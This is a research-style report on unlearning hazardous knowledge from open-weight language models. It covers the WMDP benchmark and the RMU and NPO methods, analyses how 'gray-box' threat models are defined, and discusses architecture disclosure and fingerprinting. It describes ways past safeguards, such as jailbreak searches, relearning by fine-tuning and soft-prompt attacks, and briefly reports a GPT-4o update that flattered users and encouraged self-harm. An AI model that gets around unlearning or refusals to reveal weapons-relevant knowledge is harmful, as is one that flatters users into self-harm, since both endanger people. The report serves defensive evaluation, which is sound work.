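# Gray-box attackers and hazardous-knowledge unlearning in open-weight language models

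## Unlearning, open weights and threat models

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model, or at least stopping the model from showing it. It began as a privacy tool, because a company asked to delete a person's data may need to delete it from its models as well as its databases. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. How much protection this gives depends on who is trying to recover the knowledge. Someone who has a copy of the model and knows its design and history is in a much stronger position than someone who can only type questions into a chat window. Security researchers call an attacker with partial inside knowledge a "gray-box" attacker, though they disagree about how much knowledge that means.

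### Weights, checkpoints and kinds of openness

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The architecture is the design of that function, including the number and type of its layers, their width, and the size of its vocabulary. The weights, or parameters, are the function's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts its training text well. What the model can recall about a subject such as chemistry is stored across many of these weights. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights. Fine-tuning trains a checkpoint further, usually on far less text, to give it a new skill or manner.

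*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with the same architecture can differ in how much hazardous knowledge their weights hold. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with the same 6.9-billion-parameter architecture and the same amount of text. One model got the ordinary text. For the others, the researchers first filtered out documents that touched on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), and those models did much worse on questions about it. A person who knows only the architecture therefore has none of the dangerous knowledge.

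A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. It is fully open-source, in the stricter sense, if the developer also publishes the training data and code. O'Brien and colleagues published both, but many open-weight developers keep both private. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through an interface, such as a chat page or an API, which lets other people's software use the model.

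The developer of a closed model can limit harm by screening inputs and outputs, banning accounts and withdrawing a bad version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. Users of an open-weight model can also turn off any filter that comes with it, since the filter is a separate program, and can fine-tune the weights however they like. Any protection meant to last after download has to be in the weights themselves.

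### Hazardous knowledge and how WMDP measures it

Developers want such protection because of risks they have described themselves. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT Agent. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is safer in principle because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. They also acknowledge that much of this knowledge is useful to vaccine researchers and network defenders, who could no longer get it from the model.

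Researchers need a test to measure whether unlearning has worked, but publishing one made of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, instead uses questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics, or components of it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organizations checked each one, and the team removed any that reviewers flagged as sensitive. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, while GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions.

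Li and colleagues tested the assumption that results on neighbouring knowledge carry over to dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. One model's accuracy on these questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

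The multiple-choice format is a weaker point because some questions can be answered correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore removed every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a second version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the list of options.

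A model that scores well on hazardous-knowledge questions may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, and its user may be unable to carry the plan out. Li and colleagues claim only that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help much. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. To test whether AI models help beginners in the laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, half with the internet alone and half with AI models as well. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only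 group, a difference well within chance. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Because so few participants finished, the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The knowledge can still be dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, whereas 2026 models gave better advice. Bad information was therefore part of what held the novices back, and that barrier is getting lower. A WMDP score is best read as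 a measure of one contributor to danger, whose importance may be growing.

### What unlearning aims at

The textbook definition compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. Write *D* for the training data, *S* for the forget set (the part whose influence should go) and *A* for the training procedure. The retain set is everything else, *D* without *S*. The ideal result is *A*(*D* ∖ *S*), a model trained from scratch on the retain set. Since retraining a large model costs far too much, an unlearning procedure *U* starts from the finished model and tries to end up where retraining would have. Training involves random choices, so the formal condition compares probabilities. For every set *R* of possible weights,

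$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one, even by examining the weights.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the retrained model in this definition may still answer questions about the forget set correctly. A model retrained without one article about sourdough will answer questions about baking it just as well, because thousands of other articles contain the same information. They propose the name "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept of which the forget set is only a sample. Requests to delete personal data usually call for untraining, while hazardous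 knowledge calls for unlearning in this narrower sense. The ideal is hard even to specify for hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every document in a web-sized training set that bears on virology.

In practice, then, developers settle for something they can compute. They fine-tune the model to minimize a sum of two terms,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

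where θ stands for the weights. The forget loss is high while the model still handles the forget set well. The retain loss is high when the model gets worse at everything else, and the number α sets how much that counts. Nothing in the formula mentions the retrained model. A low value means that the model behaves as the developer wished on the text the developer chose, and whether the knowledge has gone is a separate question.

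### RMU and NPO

Li and colleagues published a method along with their benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Let *h*(*t*) be the activations for token *t* at one chosen layer of the model under treatment, and *h*₀(*t*) the activations at the same layer of the original model, which stays frozen. Before training, the method draws a random direction *u* and keeps it fixed. The losses are then averages over tokens:

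$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text toward *u* scaled by a factor *c*, so the later layers receive a large, meaningless signal. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text near their original values.

In Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, barely changed (58.1% to 57.1%). The damage was concentrated in subjects close to the target. Accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the biology questions, well above the model's 31.2%. A model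 that had only lost the facts could still use that strategy, so this one has probably lost the ability to process such questions normally, as one would expect from a method that scrambles activations.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, works on the model's outputs instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it to repair gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which runs training backwards and makes the forget-set answers less and less probable. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. It goes on pushing at full strength after an answer has become very improbable, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject, a failure that Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. NPO compares the model with a reference model, normally the original checkpoint. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives to a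 forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with β a positive constant. Differentiating it shows that each example gets the same push as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). At the start *r* is 1 and the multiplier is 1. Once the answer is a tenth as probable as it used to be, the multiplier (for β = 1) is about 0.18, and it goes on shrinking toward zero. The method eases off as it succeeds.

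Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. With earlier methods, it was hard to make the model forget 10% of the authors without badly damaging it. NPO with a retain loss gave reasonable results at 50%. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining may well be easier to remove than facts repeated throughout pretraining, so success on TOFU is only weak evidence that NPO can remove knowledge of virology.

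### Suppressed or absent

Both methods could remove knowledge from the weights, or leave it there but keep it from reaching the output. Suppose a developer unlearns the birthplaces of all 200 invented authors, and the model now answers every question about them with nonsense. To test whether the birthplaces are still in the weights, the developer can teach the model 100 of them again. One invented author's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so if the knowledge was gone, the model can only guess at the remaining 100. If it starts getting those right as well, the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

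Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe a middle case between the two, in which the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but still partly recoverable. They conclude that no method they reviewed achieves removal in the strict sense. NPO, they write, can leak knowledge because a model's probabilities must sum to one. Pushing down one wording of an answer therefore pushes up others, and some of those may be paraphrases of it. Li and colleagues doubted RMU from the start, writing that because it alters only a few layers, it perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

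### Threat models

Suppressing knowledge protects as well as removing it if nobody with access to the model can undo the suppression. Judging whether anyone can requires a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The goal is what counts as success, such as correctly answering half of the questions about the forgotten material. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, such as its architecture or that it has undergone unlearning. Access is whether the attacker can send prompts, read activations or change weights. The budget is how much data, computing power and skill the attacker has available.

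The WMDP experiments show how much the apparent success of unlearning depends on the threat model. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks against Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model, using one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. In an appendix, they fine-tuned another RMU-treated model, and its cybersecurity score recovered. In these tests, unlearning withstood an attacker who could only choose prompts but failed against one who could change the weights. Li and colleagues state that their main threat model is a closed model behind an interface, and they leave relearning in open-weight models to future work.

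Whether a safeguard counts as robust also depends on how much fine-tuning the attacker can do. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often fewer, and report that their own filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Saying that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" is of little use without the number of steps, because the phrase could describe one that lasts 50 steps or one that lasts 10,000.

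Shankar and colleagues find that most published tests of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts and knows nothing about the model's internals. They compare such tests to a security audit that checks whether a door is locked but never tries to pick the lock. They consider the assumption too favorable to the defender for open-weight models, because anyone can look up the architecture and model family.

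## What "gray-box" means and where an open-weight attacker fits

Shankar and colleagues define three classes of attacker, from weakest to strongest. A black-box attacker can only send prompts. A gray-box attacker also knows the model's architecture, its family, or that the developer applied a particular unlearning procedure. A white-box attacker has the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. They match these classes to three levels of forgetting, and hold that only complete removal of the knowledge protects against a white-box attacker.

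The survey claims that structural knowledge is "freely available for every major open-source model family" and that gray-box conditions are the most practically relevant ones for open-source deployments. (It uses "open-source" loosely, to include open-weight models.) The first claim is sound for architecture and family. The second is harder to accept, because anyone who can look up an open-weight model's architecture can also download its weights, usually from the same web page, and so becomes a white-box attacker by the survey's own definition. It is therefore unclear who the gray-box attacker on an open-weight model would be.

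### One attacker, several labels

Shankar and colleagues credit their classes to a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines the classes only by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the size of each training step). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. Any attacker in between is gray-box, including one who knows the architecture but not the parameters and one who knows the parameters but not the training data.

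Suppose a developer makes a model forget the plots of a series of novels, publishes the weights and keeps the training data private, as many do. Someone who downloads that model is a white-box attacker according to Shankar and colleagues but a gray-box attacker under NIST's definition. NIST's usage is also inconsistent. In the taxonomy's section on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues write that open-weight models offer "ready white-box access", without mentioning training data.

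Other researchers are split in the same way. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), agrees with NIST's definition, and its gray-box example is a defender who has the weights but not the training data. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls an attacker with the same access white-box and adds "without training data" in brackets. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates white-box attacks with open-source models and reserves "grey-box" for people who know things like the architecture or the training regime but lack some of the parameters.

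Another definition shows that black, gray and white are not really points on one scale. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes a gray-box attacker who can only query the model, but who knows which pretrained model the developer started from, how the fine-tuning worked and how many examples it used, and has a sample of similar data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read every weight but may know almost none of these details, so neither attacker is stronger in every respect.

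Researchers label even the same attack differently. Shankar and colleagues call relearning, in which further training brings unlearned knowledge back, a gray-box attack. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats it as white-box, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that researchers often assume a black-box setting for it. A developer's claim that a model withstands gray-box attacks therefore means very little unless the developer also specifies what the attackers had to work with and what they could do.

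### What structural knowledge makes possible

Shankar and colleagues list membership inference, relearning on small datasets, and soft-prompt optimization as attacks available to their gray-box attacker. The list is wrong, because knowing the architecture, the model family, or that the model has undergone unlearning doesn't make any of these attacks possible.

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how high a probability the model assigns it. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the attacks that need only query access, so a black-box attacker can try it. Knowing the model's structure may improve the guess, because the attacker can train a similar model and compare the two. Learning that a medical record was in the training data reveals something about the patient, but the attack is of little use for recovering hazardous knowledge,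 because the attacker must already have the text in question, such as a virology paper.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider a relearning attacker who has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. Their key assumption is that the attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model. They say this could happen if the weights are openly available and the attacker has enough computing power, or if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, where customers send in examples and the provider trains the model on its own machines.

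Knowing a model's architecture is neither enough for relearning nor necessary for it. Someone who has read everything published about a closed model's architecture still cannot attempt relearning if the provider does not let customers fine-tune the model. If the provider does offer fine-tuning, a customer can attempt relearning even when the architecture has never been disclosed, because the provider's software handles the architecture. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) likewise ties the feasibility of relearning to access, noting that it is harder through an API, particularly if the provider restricts fine-tuning or monitors queries.

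Soft-prompt optimization works on a model's embeddings, the lists of *D* numbers into which the model first converts tokens. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, a typed token can only produce one of *V* fixed points in *D*-dimensional space. A soft prompt can be any point in that space, and attackers follow gradients to find a useful one. The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), which the survey cites, leaves the model's weights unchanged but assumes an adversary with complete access to the weights and activations.

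An attacker who knows only a model's architecture cannot compute its gradients, because they depend on the values of the weights. The attacker also cannot enter an invented embedding through a chat page or an ordinary API, because these accept text rather than embeddings. If a provider did accept raw embeddings, which would be unusual, the attacker could try many of them and watch how the answers changed.

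Structural knowledge does help an attacker choose a surrogate model. Vassilev and colleagues describe text strings that attackers develop on an open-weight model and that also get past the safeguards of closed models. An attacker who knows the target's family can practice on a closely related model. This works for text because anyone can paste it into a chat window, but a soft prompt found on a surrogate could not be entered that way.

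A more charitable reading is that Shankar and colleagues assume an attacker in an open-source setting has the weights. Their list of attacks would then be right, but the attacker would be white-box by their own definition. This reading fits a remark elsewhere in the survey that determined extraction of hazardous knowledge from an unlearned model requires white-box access.

### Stating knowledge and access separately

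Using "gray-box" to describe both an attacker's knowledge and their access causes confusion. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, where they count what an attacker can alter as a capability. Vassilev and colleagues similarly list "model control", the ability to modify a model's parameters, as a separate capability. They say an attacker can get it through a public fine-tuning API as well as through open weights.

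Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can both read and change its weights, so it is easy to miss that these are separate abilities. In other settings, a person may have only one of them. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change weights without seeing them, and a developer might let an outside auditor inspect weights but not train them. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines a gray-box attacker as one with partial "knowledge or access", which covers both cases without distinguishing them. Its main example is a commercial system built partly from open components, such as a public image-reading module attached to a private language model. The attacker can study the public module in full but can only query the rest.

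Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that most unlearning papers do not state the threat model under which their guarantee should hold. They recommend specifying what kinds of queries the attacker can make, what the API returns, and whether the attacker can download the weights, fine-tune them, or still get earlier checkpoints. Their experiments used the weakest attacker they thought reasonable, someone who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic. Even these questions brought out supposedly unlearned information.

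*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a similarly weak attacker, who asks plain-language questions of a model standing in for a closed one such as GPT. It also reports that unlearning methods perform poorly. Such failures are evidence about open-weight models too, because a person with the weights can ask the same questions. But passing this test would not show whether unlearning holds up when someone trains the model, and developers seldom publish tests of that. Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models.

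### FAIL, and how it carries over to unlearning

A more precise way to describe attackers has existed since before large language models were common. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, wrote about classifiers, such as those that decide whether a program is malicious. They pointed out that a commercial malware detector might combine a publicly known architecture with secret training data. It might also use some features (properties of the program) that are public and others that the company keeps secret. A single label such as "black-box" or "gray-box" doesn't describe what an attacker knows about such a system. They also found that two earlier papers had used "black-box" differently, one for an attacker who knew all the features and the other for an attacker who had only the raw data.

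Their alternative, called FAIL, describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including whether the classifier's parameters are secret.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

The framework defines knowledge and access separately. For a program with features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the attacker can read a subset *R* and change a subset *W*, and neither subset determines the other. A malware author may know that the detector checks a program's reputation score but be unable to change it. Conversely, Suciu and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes change a secret feature indirectly, without seeing it.

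Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to audit earlier work. For each attack, they checked whether the attacker's limits on each dimension had been stated and tested. For each defense, they asked whether it worked by hiding information or by making attacks harder. The designers of one defense against poisoned training data assumed that attackers did not know the training set, and had not tested the defense against attackers who knew a lot about everything else. Suciu and colleagues got around it without knowing the training set. It is easy to make the same mistake with unlearning. A method may look robust because the attackers in its tests lacked the forget set, even though a real attacker could succeed without it.

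The table below is this report's adaptation of Suciu and colleagues' FAIL framework to an unlearned language model. It omits features because a language model reads plain text and has no secret list of properties to check. Leverage, which in FAIL meant the ability to change the inputs, here means the ability to change the model itself. The original model, before unlearning, has its own row because classifiers in the 2018 framework had no earlier version that still contained something their owners wanted to remove. "Typical" means the developer has published the weights and a technical report, but not the training data.

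| What the attacker may have | Nearest FAIL dimension | Status in a typical open-weight release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Algorithm | Public | Nobody can run the weights without it |
| Weights | Algorithm | Public | Publishing them is what makes the model open-weight |
| Unlearning method | Algorithm | Public or partly inferable | Some developers describe it, and the model's behavior may hint at it |
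| Forget set | Instances | Private, though its topic is inferable | Publishing it would spread the material the developer wanted to remove |
| Original model | None | Public if the developer released it earlier, otherwise private | Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded |
| Permission to modify | Leverage | Public | Anyone with a copy can train it, and a license cannot physically prevent this |

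Shankar and colleagues define structural knowledge as knowledge of the architecture and partial knowledge of the unlearning method. Knowing the model family can also help an attacker identify the original model. The definition leaves out the weights and permission to modify them. Relearning and soft prompts depend on these, and an open-weight release provides them.

Researchers disagree most about the attacker's access to the forget set and the original model. *FIT to Forget* assumes that the forget set is private and excludes attackers who have any of it. The attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* has kept a small part. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) studies whether someone with only query access could work out which prompts a model has unlearned. For hazardous knowledge, the exact contents of the forget set may not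 matter much, because an attacker doesn't need the developer's list of documents to know which subject they want to learn about.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* assumes that the developer takes the original model offline as soon as the unlearned version is ready, so that nobody can compare the two. This is reasonable for a company that runs its model on its own servers, or for an open-weight developer who does the unlearning before the first release. The assumption fails when other people have already downloaded the original. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) instead assumes the attacker has both sets of weights and part of the unlearning data.

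*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* withholds the original model from the attacker and defends this as a conservative choice, because a method that fails against a limited attacker will probably fail against a stronger one. That is true, but it only helps when the method fails. A method that passes may still fail against an attacker who has the original model. Whether an attacker would have it depends on the history of the release, so researchers should state which case their test covers.

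### What "practical" can mean

The survey also claims that gray-box conditions are the most practically relevant. Vassilev and colleagues instead call black-box attacks the most practical, because they assume no knowledge of the system and use the same interface as everyone else. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, since "practical" can mean that an assumption is true of real attackers, that it is easy to satisfy, or that a tester can easily reproduce it.

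Evidence about real attackers is thin. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that academic researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do. For instance, researchers assumed that attackers could alter large fractions of the training data or send very large numbers of queries, but companies often restrict both. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue from case studies that real attackers use simple tactics.

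An open-weight release removes much of the restriction that Grosse and colleagues observed, because the developer hands over the model. But the point about simple tactics still applies. A person who could fine-tune a downloaded model may well just reword the question. Shankar and colleagues offer no evidence either way. The real incidents they use to motivate their survey are a lawyer filing invented court citations, Italy suspending ChatGPT over data protection, and a ruling that Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares. None of these involved anyone trying to recover unlearned knowledge.

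The claim is stronger if "practical" means easy to satisfy. Looking up an architecture takes minutes and costs nothing, so it makes little sense to assume that an attacker hasn't done it. But downloading the weights of an open-weight model is also free. The attacker then needs hardware, data and the skill to use them, which are harder to get. Grosse and colleagues argue that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost, so the cost of recovering the unlearned knowledge is more informative than whether the attacker is labeled gray-box or white-box. Because structural knowledge and the weights are both free to obtain, there is equally good reason to include each in every threat model for an open-weight release.

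An attacker who knows a model's structure but lacks its weights is rather awkward to simulate when the model is downloadable, because the tester has to ignore files that anyone can get. It is simpler to give the test attacker the weights and record how much data and training it took to recover the unlearned knowledge. The survey's gray-box attacker makes more sense when a company runs a modified version of a well-known open model on its own servers. Outsiders may know the model's family and architecture, and may have read that the company applied unlearning, but they can't get the modified weights.

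## Why architecture and model family are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to publish its architecture as well, because running the model requires knowing how the weights are arranged into layers and what each layer calculates. The model family is usually public too, though for weaker reasons. Developers want people to know it, and it can usually be identified from the downloaded files. The family is harder to identify when a company runs a model on its own servers without naming it, but outsiders can often make a good guess from the model's answers.

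### What comes with the weights

Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, publishes the following files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models:

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Five weight files | 16.4 GB in total | The parameters |
| Index | 33 KB | Which weight file holds which part of the network |
| Configuration file | 728 bytes | The dimensions and settings of the architecture |
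| Tokenizer files | About 16 MB | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens |
| Generation settings | 239 bytes | Default settings for producing text |
| Model card | 17 KB | The developer's description of the model |
| License | 11 KB | The terms of use |

The small configuration file contains nearly all the network's dimensions. Qwen's file lists 36 layers, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and a width of 4,096, which is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the network. It also gives the model type as "qwen3", which reveals the family, and specifies the activation function, a simple nonlinear formula that the network applies between matrix multiplications. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains what the fields mean.

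Users also need a program that carries out the model's calculations. For Qwen3-8B, that program is part of Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. Qwen warns that versions of the library older than 4.51.0 stop with an error, because they don't include the code for this architecture. Someone with an older version can't use it to run the model, even if they have downloaded all the parameters.

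Leaving out the configuration file would not hide much. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) describes safetensors, the format that more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face use for their weights. A safetensors file begins with a readable list of the names and shapes of its tensors (arrays of numbers, such as matrices). The matrix that turns Qwen3-8B's tokens into numbers has 151,936 rows and 4,096 columns, which give the vocabulary size and the width. The layer numbers in the tensor names show how many layers the model has. The shapes do not show which activation function the network uses or how it keeps track of word order, but a skilled person could try the common options and see which produce sensible text.

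A developer can keep part of the design secret only by holding back part of the model or controlling where it runs. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some layers on the developer's own servers, tying the model to particular secure hardware, and encrypting the model so that it only accepts inputs the developer has encrypted. This kind of encryption currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3-8B. Casper and colleagues do not count any of these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

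### Working out the parameter count of Qwen3-8B

The published dimensions are enough to calculate the model's exact parameter count. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. Attention uses several "heads" in parallel. Each query head compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then collects their values. In Qwen3-8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values.

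The configuration file supplies these numbers:

- width *d* = 4,096
- layers *L* = 36
- query heads *q* = 32, and key-value heads *k* = 8
- head size *h* = 128
- MLP width *m* = 12,288
- vocabulary size *V* = 151,936

The model needs one matrix to turn tokens into numbers and another to turn the final numbers back into token probabilities. Each has *V* rows and *d* columns. Some models use the same matrix for both jobs, but a setting in the configuration file shows that Qwen3-8B keeps them separate. Together they have

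$$2Vd = 2 \times 151{,}936 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}244{,}659{,}712$$

parameters.

The attention part of each layer has four matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. The query and output matrices have *d* × *qh* entries each, and the key and value matrices have *d* × *kh* each:

$$2d(qh + kh) = 2 \times 4{,}096 \times (4{,}096 + 1{,}024) = 41{,}943{,}040.$$

The MLP has three matrices of *d* × *m* entries:

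$$3dm = 3 \times 4{,}096 \times 12{,}288 = 150{,}994{,}944.$$

Each layer also has a few short lists of numbers that keep the activations at a steady scale, which add 2*d* + 2*h* = 8,448 parameters. That makes 192,946,432 per layer. After the last layer comes one more such list, with *d* entries. The total is

$$1{,}244{,}659{,}712 + 36 \times 192{,}946{,}432 + 4{,}096 = 8{,}190{,}735{,}360.$$

This agrees with Qwen's model card, which lists 8.2 billion parameters overall and 6.95 billion without the two vocabulary matrices. It also agrees with the size of the download. The configuration file specifies a number format that takes two bytes per parameter, so 8.19 billion parameters come to 16.4 GB.

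The configuration file gives the sizes of the matrices but not how many there are. The program code shows that the MLP has three. Someone who assumed two, as in many older designs, would calculate about 6.4 billion parameters and expect a 12.8 GB download. The mismatch with the real files would show them that they had the architecture wrong.

### Why developers name the family

Developers of derived models often state which model they started from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field called "base_model" for this purpose. The website uses it to display the base model on the derived model's page, and visitors can search in the other direction for everything that people have built from a given model. The field covers four relationships:

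- A fine-tune is a further-trained version of the base model.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that users add to the base model.
- A quantized version stores the same weights less precisely, to save memory.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, so its entry is a list.

The documentation's example of a base model is Zephyr-7B, which the WMDP paper used to test RMU. A publisher who fills in the base-model field after unlearning a model also tells everyone where to find the original.

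Publishers don't have to name the base model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends that they state the base model, the license and the training datasets, but the company's *LLM Course documentation* notes that people can publish a model without a model card. Publishers can also name the wrong base model, by mistake or on purpose.

Major developers have little reason to hide the family, since a recognizable name attracts users. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-8B repeats the numbers of layers and heads from the configuration file. Qwen has also published Qwen3-8B-Base, the same model before it was trained to be an assistant, and its card lists identical dimensions. Some licenses require derived models to carry the family name. Wu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 license, which requires "Llama 3" in the name. They also report that only 37% of publicly released models came with any license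 information in July 2024, so compliance is probably patchy.

The EU's AI Act gives some developers a legal incentive to publish their model's architecture. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and separate information for companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights, "the information on the model architecture" and information on how to use the model. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

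The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. The most capable open-weight models, for which hazardous knowledge is the greatest concern, may therefore not qualify. This makes little practical difference, since users need the architecture to run these models anyway. The exemption also does not explicitly require providers to name the model they started from, so it gives them more reason to publish the architecture than the model family.

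### Recognizing a model from its weights

When a publisher conceals a model's origin, an investigator can compare the model's fingerprint with those of known models. A fingerprint is a set of measurements that stays similar when someone modifies a model but differs between models trained separately. Two models with the same architecture start training from different random weights and usually see different data, so their final weights are very different. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights much less. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used this difference to reconstruct family trees of models from weights alone.

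Wu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called TensorGuard, on eight base models from five families and 50 models that others had derived from them. The method feeds random inputs into a sample of the model's weight matrices and measures how strongly each matrix responds. For an input *x* and a matrix *W*, the output is *o* = *xW*, and the method calculates the gradient of the output's length with respect to *W*, which is *x*ᵀ*o*/‖*o*‖. It summarizes these gradients, along with the model's parameter count and number of layers, in 16 numbers. A clustering program groups models whose numbers are similar.

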